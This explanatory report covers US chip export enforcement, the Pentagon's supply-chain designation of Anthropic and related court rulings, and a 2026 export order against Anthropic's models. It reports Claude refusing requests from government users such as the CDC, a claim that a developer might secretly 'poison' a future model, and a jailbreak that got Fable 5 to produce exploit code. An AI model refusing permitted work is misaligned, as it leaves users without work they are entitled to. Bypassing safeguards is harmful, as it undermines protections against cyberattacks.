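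BIS has imposed its largest recent penalties on companies that sell chipmaking equipment and design tools. Fortune (2026) reported that Applied Materials received a $252 million civil penalty for shipping $126 million of equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary. The penalty was twice the value of the goods, the most the law allows by that measure. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, agreed to pay BIS $95 million, along with criminal fines and forfeitures, over transfers to a Chinese university. Such penalties give large American companies good reason to spend money on compliance, but they deter shell companies with no assets and defendants who stay abroad much less.

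The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is small for this job. Congress gave it $191 million for fiscal 2024 to license and police everything on the control list. The Southeast Asian company in the Super Micro case allegedly bought servers worth 13 times that amount. BIS had several hundred employees and only about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) made a similar comparison after reviewing four federal cases, all of which involved shell companies and false paperwork. More money would pay for more visits, but the replica servers are a reason to want a check that doesn't depend on visual inspection.

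### Locating a chip from its response time

A chip can help prove where it is by answering a message quickly. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key built into its hardware and sends it back, and the server measures how long this took. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

Maximum distance = round-trip time × signal speed ÷ 2

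Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. Radio links can nearly match the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometers per millisecond, so a cautious inspector would use that higher speed.

| Round-trip time | Limit at fiber speed | Limit at light speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 milliseconds | 200 km | 300 km |
| 8 milliseconds | 800 km | 1,200 km |
| 20 milliseconds | 2,000 km | 3,000 km |

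Suppose the operator of a data center in Johor, just across the border from Singapore, says it still has its H200s. A server in Singapore contacts one of the chips and gets a reply in 8 milliseconds, most of which is processing time in the chip and the network equipment. The chip must be within 1,200 kilometers of the server. It can't be in China, because even the island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds.

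An owner can delay an answer but can't make it arrive sooner than physics allows, so routing the message through another country can only make the chip look farther from the server. A replica server would fail the test immediately, and the owner can't have a different computer near the server answer for the chip unless someone extracts the chip's secret key.

A slow answer proves much less. If the Johor chip took 20 milliseconds to respond because the network was busy, it could be in Johor or in Hainan. The verifier would have to repeat the test or compare results from servers in several places. Checks are harder near borders. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometers from China, so a server there could rule out China only if the answer arrived in little more than a millisecond, assuming the signal could travel at light speed. Verifiers would need servers close to the data centers they check, and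 even then they could usually confirm a country or region but not a building.

Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had developed optional software that estimates a chip's location from delays in its messages to Nvidia's servers. An Nvidia official compared the software's accuracy to that of other internet location services. That is adequate for customers tracking their own equipment, but a test meant to catch smugglers has to work even when the chip's owner is trying to defeat it.

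A smuggler could also disconnect the chips. If they stopped responding, that wouldn't prove they were in China, because some legitimate owners keep their machines offline for security. But BIS would know within days which data center to visit. By comparison, the manufacturer's audit in the Super Micro case came in August 2025, about three months after the largest shipments that prosecutors describe.

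### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would make sellers verify where exported chips are. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. Negotiators later put language from it into the annual defense bill.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main provisions of the March version. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. It could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and the department would choose which kinds are acceptable.

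The bill does not necessarily require signals from the chip. Regular audits at the buyer's site or statements from companies could be enough, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). If the department accepted either one alone, the law would add little to the checks that the Super Micro defendants allegedly tried to fool. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, points out that the text calls the audits "periodic", which doesn't mean unannounced, and that an owner who knows the date can prepare.

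The bill also limits the department to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day it becomes law. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking. He said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The department would have a strong basis for requiring signals from the chip if Foster is right, but it might have to settle for audits if the association is right.

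The main requirement doesn't cover chips already in China. Neither a location check nor an inspection would show who is using a chip.

### Security, privacy and cost

Nvidia publicly objects on security grounds. In August 2025, its chief security officer wrote that building backdoors and kill switches into chips would help hackers and hostile governments, and that Nvidia's chips had neither. A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, and a kill switch lets someone turn it off remotely. Any feature required in every chip is an attractive target, because one flaw could affect hundreds of thousands of machines.

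Defenders of the proposal answer that a location check does not require a kill switch. The chip only has to sign a number and return it, and Nvidia's data-center chips can already use built-in keys to prove that they are genuine. This is a good answer to the kill-switch claim, but it only partly addresses the broader security worry, since the software that handles the messages could still contain a flaw. A design that outside researchers could inspect, with no command for changing how the chip runs, would reduce that risk.

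China raised the same concern a few days before Nvidia's statement. Its internet regulator summoned the company on July 31, 2025, to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Beijing had a commercial reason to discourage purchases of American chips, but its suspicion isn't absurd. A foreign government that can require a location check might later require something more intrusive, and Chinese buyers would have no say. Even if the current design can't shut down a chip, as Nvidia says, a later update might add that ability.

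Customers outside China also have privacy concerns, because regular signals could reveal when a company moves its equipment or takes it offline. The verifier could limit this by recording only whether a chip is in an approved area, and keeping detailed measurements only when a chip fails that check. Most large data centers are hard to hide, so their locations are often public anyway. A government customer running classified work offline would need a different arrangement, probably inspections.

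The messages would cost very little. The larger costs are engineering, servers near data centers and staff to follow up when a chip doesn't respond. Those costs are easier to justify for a server that sells for hundreds of thousands of dollars than for a gaming card. They also seem modest compared with sending inspectors to count servers that may be fake.

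## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use

In March 2026 the Pentagon excluded an American company, Anthropic, from its supply chain, using procurement law rather than export controls. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its AI model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person making the decision. Anthropic challenged the exclusion in court, winning in California in August and losing in Washington in September, so part of the exclusion was still in force in late November.

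### How a contract term became a security designation

American intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it added an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms for military customers were looser than its commercial terms. They allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two limits and couldn't directly see how the military used Claude.

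In fall 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" in every contract for AI services. After that, a compromise with Anthropic would have required an exception to a department-wide rule.

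Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave different reasons for the two exclusions. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. A better model might remove that objection. He also argued that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully hold records on millions of people but lack the staff to study them, while a model could read them all. A contract that permits every lawful use offers no protection where the law has such a gap.

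The Pentagon held that the government, not its suppliers, decides how to fight within the law. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier, so the two sides could have parted at that point.

Hegseth gave Amodei an ultimatum on February 24. If Anthropic did not accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on February 27, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or possibly invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense requires. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since together they implied that Claude was both too risky to use and too important to do without.

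Anthropic publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving agencies like the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk, and that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Read literally, his order would have stopped an aircraft maker with military contracts from using Claude even to answer questions from airline customers.

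The Pentagon prepared the paperwork afterward. Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Anthropic, wrote a four-page risk memorandum dated March 2. Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received notice of it on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." A day or two later, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Pentagon offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

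### What the two statutes allow

Hegseth relied on two laws at once. Congress passed the first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, in 2010 to protect sensitive military computer systems from tampering. The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and defines supply chain risk more broadly.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
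| What they might do | sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" the product |
| What the Pentagon can do | exclude the supplier from work on national security systems | exclude the supplier's products from its systems and from contractors' work for it |
| Main safeguard | written findings and an explanation to Congress | notice to the supplier and a chance to respond, which the Pentagon can postpone in urgent cases |
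| Where the supplier can sue | federal district court | only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |

Both laws require the Pentagon to consider whether less intrusive measures would be enough. Section 3252 also requires the Secretary to tell Congress which measures he considered, and Pentagon regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

Unlike most companies that object to an export-control decision, an excluded supplier can use ordinary legal procedures to challenge its exclusion in court. Anthropic filed both of its cases on March 9. The government conceded that Hegseth had no statutory basis for banning contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic, but it defended its other actions against the company.

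### Could Anthropic withhold Claude from the military?

Michael wrote in his memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation if the company thought the Pentagon had crossed one of its red lines. If that were true, it would be a strong reason to remove the model quickly.

Anthropic answered with evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model after delivering it to the Pentagon or a contractor. It also cannot patch Claude in place. It has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before anyone uses it for operations. The government's lawyers then changed their argument. They wrote that access to a deployed model was not the Pentagon's "true concern", and said that Anthropic might instead secretly "poison" a future version.

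The second argument is better than the first. A developer's training shapes which requests a model refuses, and testers can try only a small share of the requests users will make. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that, according to the D.C. Circuit, built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks government users requested. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Such a refusal can happen without anyone acting in bad faith, and during a battle it could lead to deaths.

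But a model from OpenAI or Google could also refuse a lawful request that its testers never tried. The government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose inner workings outsiders cannot readily inspect. The Pentagon's case therefore depended on whether it could trust Anthropic as a supplier, and Michael cited two incidents.

The first was a December 2025 meeting in which, Michael said, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. In the second, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) notes that media reports in the court record identify the contractor as the software company Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president,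 Nicolás Maduro, on January 3.

The phone call is better evidence for the Pentagon than the Maduro episode. An officer in combat can't wait for a company to answer the phone, even if the call concerns only the two prohibited uses. In the Maduro episode, Michael identified nothing that Anthropic did to stop the use. Amodei also told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to that use, and Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

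All of this gives the Pentagon good reason to prefer another supplier, but it is weaker support for a formal finding of supply-chain risk, since the Pentagon could simply have stopped buying Claude. Anthropic's lawyer made that point to the D.C. Circuit in May, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The government replied in the California case that ordinary purchasing decisions would not deal with Anthropic as a subcontractor. For example, a company writing software for the Navy might use Claude without the Navy having chosen it. This gap is real, but Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, noted that Michael never mentioned it in his memorandum and that ordinary procurement rules also appear to cover subcontractors.

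### The California case and the evidence of retaliation

On March 26, Lin temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the section 3252 designation. Her injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from changing suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay.

In her final ruling on August 27, Lin sided with Anthropic on nearly every claim. She held that section 3252 targets covert acts such as hacking and hidden code. Anthropic had stated its terms openly and argued for them for months, and she found no basis to suspect it would turn to sabotage. She wrote that a vendor does not become a potential adversary because it "asks probing questions or stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms".

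The Pentagon had also skipped steps that the law requires. Hegseth asserted that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered any, and his letters to Congress did not discuss them. Michael wrote the risk assessment himself while negotiating a contract with Anthropic, although the regulations assign the assessment to the under secretary for intelligence.

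Lin's finding of retaliation is the most important part of the judgment, because the First Amendment limits the government whichever statute it uses. A company that claims retaliation must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can win if it proves that it would have done the same even without the speech.

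Anthropic's evidence on the third point came largely from the government's statements. Hegseth's announcement attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Trump called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Michael's memorandum, the only analysis behind the designation, listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. Lin also considered it significant that Trump and Hegseth announced the punishment before the Pentagon had prepared its case, and that Michael was still close to a deal the day after the determination.

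The government replied that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without penalty, and that the Pentagon acted only after the company rejected the contract term. Hegseth's February 24 ultimatum supports this, since it allowed Anthropic to avoid the designation by accepting the term.

Lin answered that accepting the ultimatum wouldn't have helped. Government lawyers had since written that Anthropic might secretly alter its models "regardless of" what the contract allowed. That shows a mismatch between the ultimatum and the risk the government later described, but it doesn't prove that speech caused the designation. The breadth of the February 27 orders is stronger evidence of that. Anthropic's refusal explains why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, but not why the Treasury had to stop as well or why contractors had to end business unrelated to the military.

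Lin also found that the government had violated due process by acting before Anthropic had a chance to respond. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, along with some claims against agencies that had taken no final action.

### The D.C. Circuit's two decisions

Anthropic also asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the section 4713 exclusion while it considered the case, but the court refused on April 8. In its *Order* (2026), the court accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but described this as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". It gave more weight to the danger of interfering with the military's choice of AI supplier during an active conflict.

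In that order, the judges did not decide whether the exclusion was lawful, a question they called "novel and difficult." They sped up the case and told both sides to explain how Anthropic could affect its models before and after delivery. On June 3 the Pentagon reaffirmed its decision. Anthropic then filed a second petition as a precaution (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*), and the court combined it with the first.

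On September 25 the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion (No. 26-1049), and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. They held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk under section 4713. Katsas accepted that Anthropic acted with noble intentions but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't forever keep using old models "trapped in amber", as Katsas put it, so it didn't need to find that the company could switch off a deployed model. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his concern that "overly constrained AI models" could shut down unexpectedly and make important operations fail.

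### Where the judges disagree

Katsas and Lin were interpreting different statutory language on what counts as a risk, so their readings do not conflict. Section 3252 requires an "adversary" who might "subvert" a system, while section 4713 covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. Katsas wrote that his court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, the narrower law.

His main disagreement was with Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by CCIA, a technology trade group that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, describes how each side read the statute. The majority took "manipulate" a product to mean skillfully arrange, operate or control it, and "deny" a function to mean decline to allow it. Henderson read "manipulate" in light of the terms listed with it, "sabotage" and "maliciously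 introduce unwanted function". She concluded that Congress meant "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means".

Suppose a company supplies the Army with satellite images under a contract that bars their use for choosing targets, and can cut off the feed if the Army breaks the contract. The company might qualify as a supply-chain risk under the majority's definitions, because it controls its product and can decline to allow one of its functions. Henderson's definitions would exclude it because it told the Army about the limit before the Army signed. Her reading fits the text better, because the more specific verbs before "manipulate" add very little if that word covers any skillful control of a product. The majority can reply that Congress wrote "any person" into this law where the older one had "adversary", which suggests that Congress wanted a broader power.

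Lin found no sign that the Pentagon had considered less intrusive measures. The D.C. Circuit majority said that Hegseth had chosen "a clean break" over the delay, expense and uncertainty of examining every contractor's use of Claude. That reason is sensible, but it is hard to find in the record, where Hegseth simply asserts that other measures were not available.

Section 4713 normally requires the Pentagon to give a supplier notice and a chance to respond before excluding it. Hegseth claimed an urgent national security interest and skipped this step. The majority held that the Constitution allowed him to act first and hear from Anthropic afterward. It also held that any violation of the statute was harmless, because Anthropic received the supporting documents on March 19, responded, and still lost.

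Lin saw no urgency in the section 3252 case and would not assume that an earlier hearing would have been pointless. The Pentagon's timetable supports her, since the department gave itself six months to stop using a product it described as an urgent threat. The government could fairly answer that replacing even dangerous software takes time. The majority's argument about harm is less convincing. Hegseth had announced in February that his decision was final, so his refusal to reverse it in June is weak evidence of what he would have done if he had heard Anthropic before committing himself publicly.

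The two courts disagree most sharply about speech. The majority agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but found that the Pentagon acted because the company rejected an essential contract term. Lin found that the company's public criticism was a substantial reason for the government's actions.

The courts differed partly because they were reviewing different actions. Lin reviewed Trump's and Hegseth's February 27 orders as well as a designation, and those orders contain most of the hostile language and reach furthest beyond the military. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, which follows more naturally from a failed negotiation. But both designations came from the same determination and rest largely on Michael's memorandum, so the courts also drew different conclusions from much of the same evidence.

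Henderson's dissent was about the meaning of the statute. It therefore leaves Anthropic without a vote from the D.C. Circuit on retaliation.

### What the other AI companies accepted

The Pentagon gave Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI agreements of up to $200 million each in July 2025, the same maximum as Anthropic's. Hegseth's January instruction applied to every contract for AI services, so all three faced the "any lawful use" term in new contracts. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised the company's concerns. He apparently didn't name them, but his remark suggests that Anthropic's main competitors were not insisting on the same two exclusions.

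OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a leaked message to employees, Amodei dismissed a "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". He had a commercial reason to criticize a competitor that was taking over his customer. His description is closer to the truth if the layer can't block requests. If it can, it could restrict the military more directly than Anthropic's two exclusions did, because those were only written terms.

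Employees of Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. In the California case, 38 people working in AI warned that the government's actions would discourage open debate about the technology's dangers.

Henderson wrote that any company replacing Anthropic would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk a designation of its own. A company that already accepts every lawful use faces little risk of that at first. But if it later finds its model unreliable at some military task, it has less freedom to restrict that use than Anthropic had in 2025.

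### What the designation cost Anthropic

The Pentagon had canceled its contracts with Anthropic by April, according to the D.C. Circuit. The dispute also hurt Anthropic's business with other customers. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about being associated with it.

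Anthropic forecast that if all the government's actions stood, it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and related customers, and its total 2026 revenue would fall by several billion dollars. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic said the designation had already cost it billions. The California record supports only the forecast, and Lin's injunction blocked the broadest measures after less than a month, so the actual loss was probably much smaller.

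The dispute may also have helped Anthropic. Amodei told employees that the public saw the company as "the heroes" and that its app had risen to second place in the App Store. In March, he said publicly that the designation would not affect the "vast majority" of customers. The government cited reports of Anthropic's growing revenue in April and June as evidence that the company had suffered no real stigma. Lin gave this evidence little weight because her injunction was already protecting the company by then.

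### Agencies that still wanted its models

Federal agencies quickly obeyed Trump's February order. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, suspended Anthropic's models the same day, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude. The Treasury announced on March 2 that it was ending all use.

Five weeks later, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it offered for defensive cybersecurity work. The company had already briefed senior officials at several agencies, and on April 17 Amodei discussed "opportunities for collaboration" with the White House. News reports around that time said that the Office of Management and Budget was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun deploying it.

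The National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon, which was supposed to be removing Anthropic's products from all its systems at the time. Lin treated the government's interest in Mythos as evidence that officials did not really believe Anthropic would sabotage its software. A more charitable explanation is that an agency might accept some risk from a supplier to get a tool that finds dangerous software flaws, and still not want that supplier's model in a weapon. But Michael had called the threat "unacceptable" and made no such distinction in his memorandum. The government offered no evidence to explain the difference. In June, it began a separate dispute by restricting two of Anthropic's models under export law.

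### What remains in force

After September 25, the government's four actions stood as follows.

| Action | Result |
|---|---|
| Trump's order to stop using Anthropic's technology | Lin barred agencies from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors' business with Anthropic | Lin set it aside |
| Designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Lin set it aside |
| Exclusion under 41 U.S.C. 4713 | upheld and in force |

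A defense contractor can't use Claude on a Navy project but can use it in work for a bank, or for a civilian agency that allows it.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, before either the same three judges or the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. Anthropic also argues that it received weaker notice protections than alleged foreign terrorist organizations, which under the court's own precedents get a chance to respond unless the government shows a particular need for speed. In August, the D.C. Circuit had applied the same requirement to Hesai, which the Pentagon had labeled a Chinese military company.

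The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on November 20 that the full court would probably rehear the case, because the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a prediction, but Henderson's dissent and the conflict with Lin over speech give the other judges reasons to rehear this one.

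Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported in August that the government was likely to appeal Lin's judgment as well. If it does and the Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from California, agrees with Lin about retaliation, two federal appeals courts will have disagreed about why the government punished Anthropic. The Supreme Court would then have a stronger reason to hear the dispute.

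## The June 2026 export order against Anthropic's models

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it turned both models off for everyone. The department withdrew the order on June 30. The US government had never enforced export controls against access to an AI model, and it is still unclear whether the law allows this.

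### The control on weights that BIS never enforced

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had tried to control AI models once before. Entry 4E091, part of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. BIS used training compute as a proxy for capability because models trained with more of it generally perform better. It did not control weaker models because their weights were already stored around the world and foreign developers had similar models.

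The entry required a license for every destination, and BIS would review applications with a presumption of denial. BIS reasoned that a single leak could be permanent, because whoever got the weights could copy them and send them anywhere. A license exception made the control much looser by letting companies headquartered in the United States or 18 other places, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, keep the weights in most of the world if they met security conditions.

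BIS also exempted published model weights. It knew of no open model above the threshold, and it judged that the benefits of open release outweighed the risks for the time being. Closed models weaker than the best open one were also exempt, because there is little reason to steal a model when a better one is freely available. The control would therefore have loosened each time someone published a stronger open model.

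The rule added no restrictions on API access, which BIS saw as a safer way to share advanced models because the developer keeps the weights and can therefore keep the safeguards in place. The June 2026 order reflected a different concern, that users could bypass the safeguards without having the weights.

Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with the rule, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. That month the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told enforcement officials not to enforce it, the law firm Akin reported in *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The rule's control on model weights was still in the regulations, unenforced, when the government acted against Anthropic in June 2026, and BIS did not remove it until that November. Even if enforced, the control would not have affected Anthropic's ordinary users.

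### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use and blocked many cybersecurity tasks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for defensive cybersecurity. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organizations had helped test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total.

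The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic needed a license to export or transfer the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, adds that he threatened civil and criminal penalties but didn't explain why the restriction was necessary.

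The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. A billing address or an internet connection can suggest a customer's location but not their nationality. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so within hours it cut off all customers from the models under the order. Its other models stayed available.

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on June 15, and talks continued daily. On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter that allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. He listed the partners in an annex and extended the permission to their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. This makes sense if officials were mainly concerned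 about who was using the model, since they could approve the Mythos partners one by one.

Lutnick withdrew the whole order on June 30. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited BIS's evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the models and said neither needed a license any longer. Fable 5 returned the next day, but Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on giving Mythos 5 to more of its partners.

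The quoted statement sets no conditions, but Anthropic published four commitments the same day:

- It will give government testers early access to models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
- It will tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
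- It will work with the government and other companies on a voluntary security standard.

Anthropic was already doing some of this work. The June 26 letter also mentioned a commitment on "protocols and standards and releases" but didn't elaborate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Nothing in the published terms makes these promises legally binding, though BIS could still respond to a broken one with another letter.

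### The dispute over the jailbreak

An administration official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* said the government acted after another company claimed to have found a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do something its safeguards are supposed to block. That company was Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Before acting, officials tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

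*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes a fuller account from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that Anthropic refused when the administration asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He described the danger as the "operability of a cyber weapon".

Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the night the order arrived, the company said it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass. The demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find.

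By June 30, Anthropic had reviewed the report with Amazon and the government, and it acknowledged that Fable had in one case also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. But every other model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's much less capable Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic attributed the result to the design of its safeguards. Smaller AI systems called classifiers monitor conversations and block risky requests. The company sets them to block many harmless requests too, as a safety margin. A jailbreak can get some of those harmless requests through without unlocking the model's dangerous abilities, and Anthropic says this happened here.

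The public accounts differ on whether the flaws were already known, which an outside expert could check. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an article by the law firm Mayer Brown that draws on news reports, describes a bypass that gave access to Fable's ability to find previously unknown flaws and write working attacks. Anthropic says the flaws were known. The company has an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but it makes a specific claim and names the models it tested. The government has offered much less detail.

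Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the original and the revised safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's account is accurate, the department's own experts thought well of the safeguards that its Secretary had found inadequate, though strong safeguards can still have one serious gap.

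The official who spoke to Axios also argued that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, which might take a few weeks. This argument supports a short delay better than an open-ended license requirement, and it depends less on how bad this jailbreak was. But it applies equally to any other model with similar abilities.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also interrupts more ordinary coding work, which an older model then handles. The 99 percent figure is for one known technique and is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block a new one. Anthropic thinks no developer can currently make a model immune to jailbreaks. If that is right, and one narrow jailbreak is enough to justify an order, BIS could restrict almost any leading model whenever it chose.

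Anthropic has since proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, to score jailbreaks on how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many tasks they work for, how easily an attacker can use them and how easy they are to find. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon jailbreak would score very low on the first measure. With a common scale, the two sides could have argued about something more definite than whether the jailbreak was "narrow".

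### The two authorities Lutnick cited

Lutnick's letter was an is-informed letter, so BIS did not have to publish a rule first. According to Mayer Brown, Lutnick cited two provisions, neither of which was the authority concerning weapons of mass destruction that Just Security had discussed.

Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A model that is unusually good at finding software flaws could reasonably count as one. It is more doubtful that the department followed the required procedure. Two Democratic and two Republican House members questioned this in a June 18 letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether the department had completed the interagency and public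 notice process, which they said the section requires before the department identifies a technology for control.

The government could reasonably argue that, in an emergency, an interim control is of little use if it has to wait for a long public process. But if calling a control "interim" lets the department skip that process altogether, the department can control a technology indefinitely without explaining why the technology qualifies.

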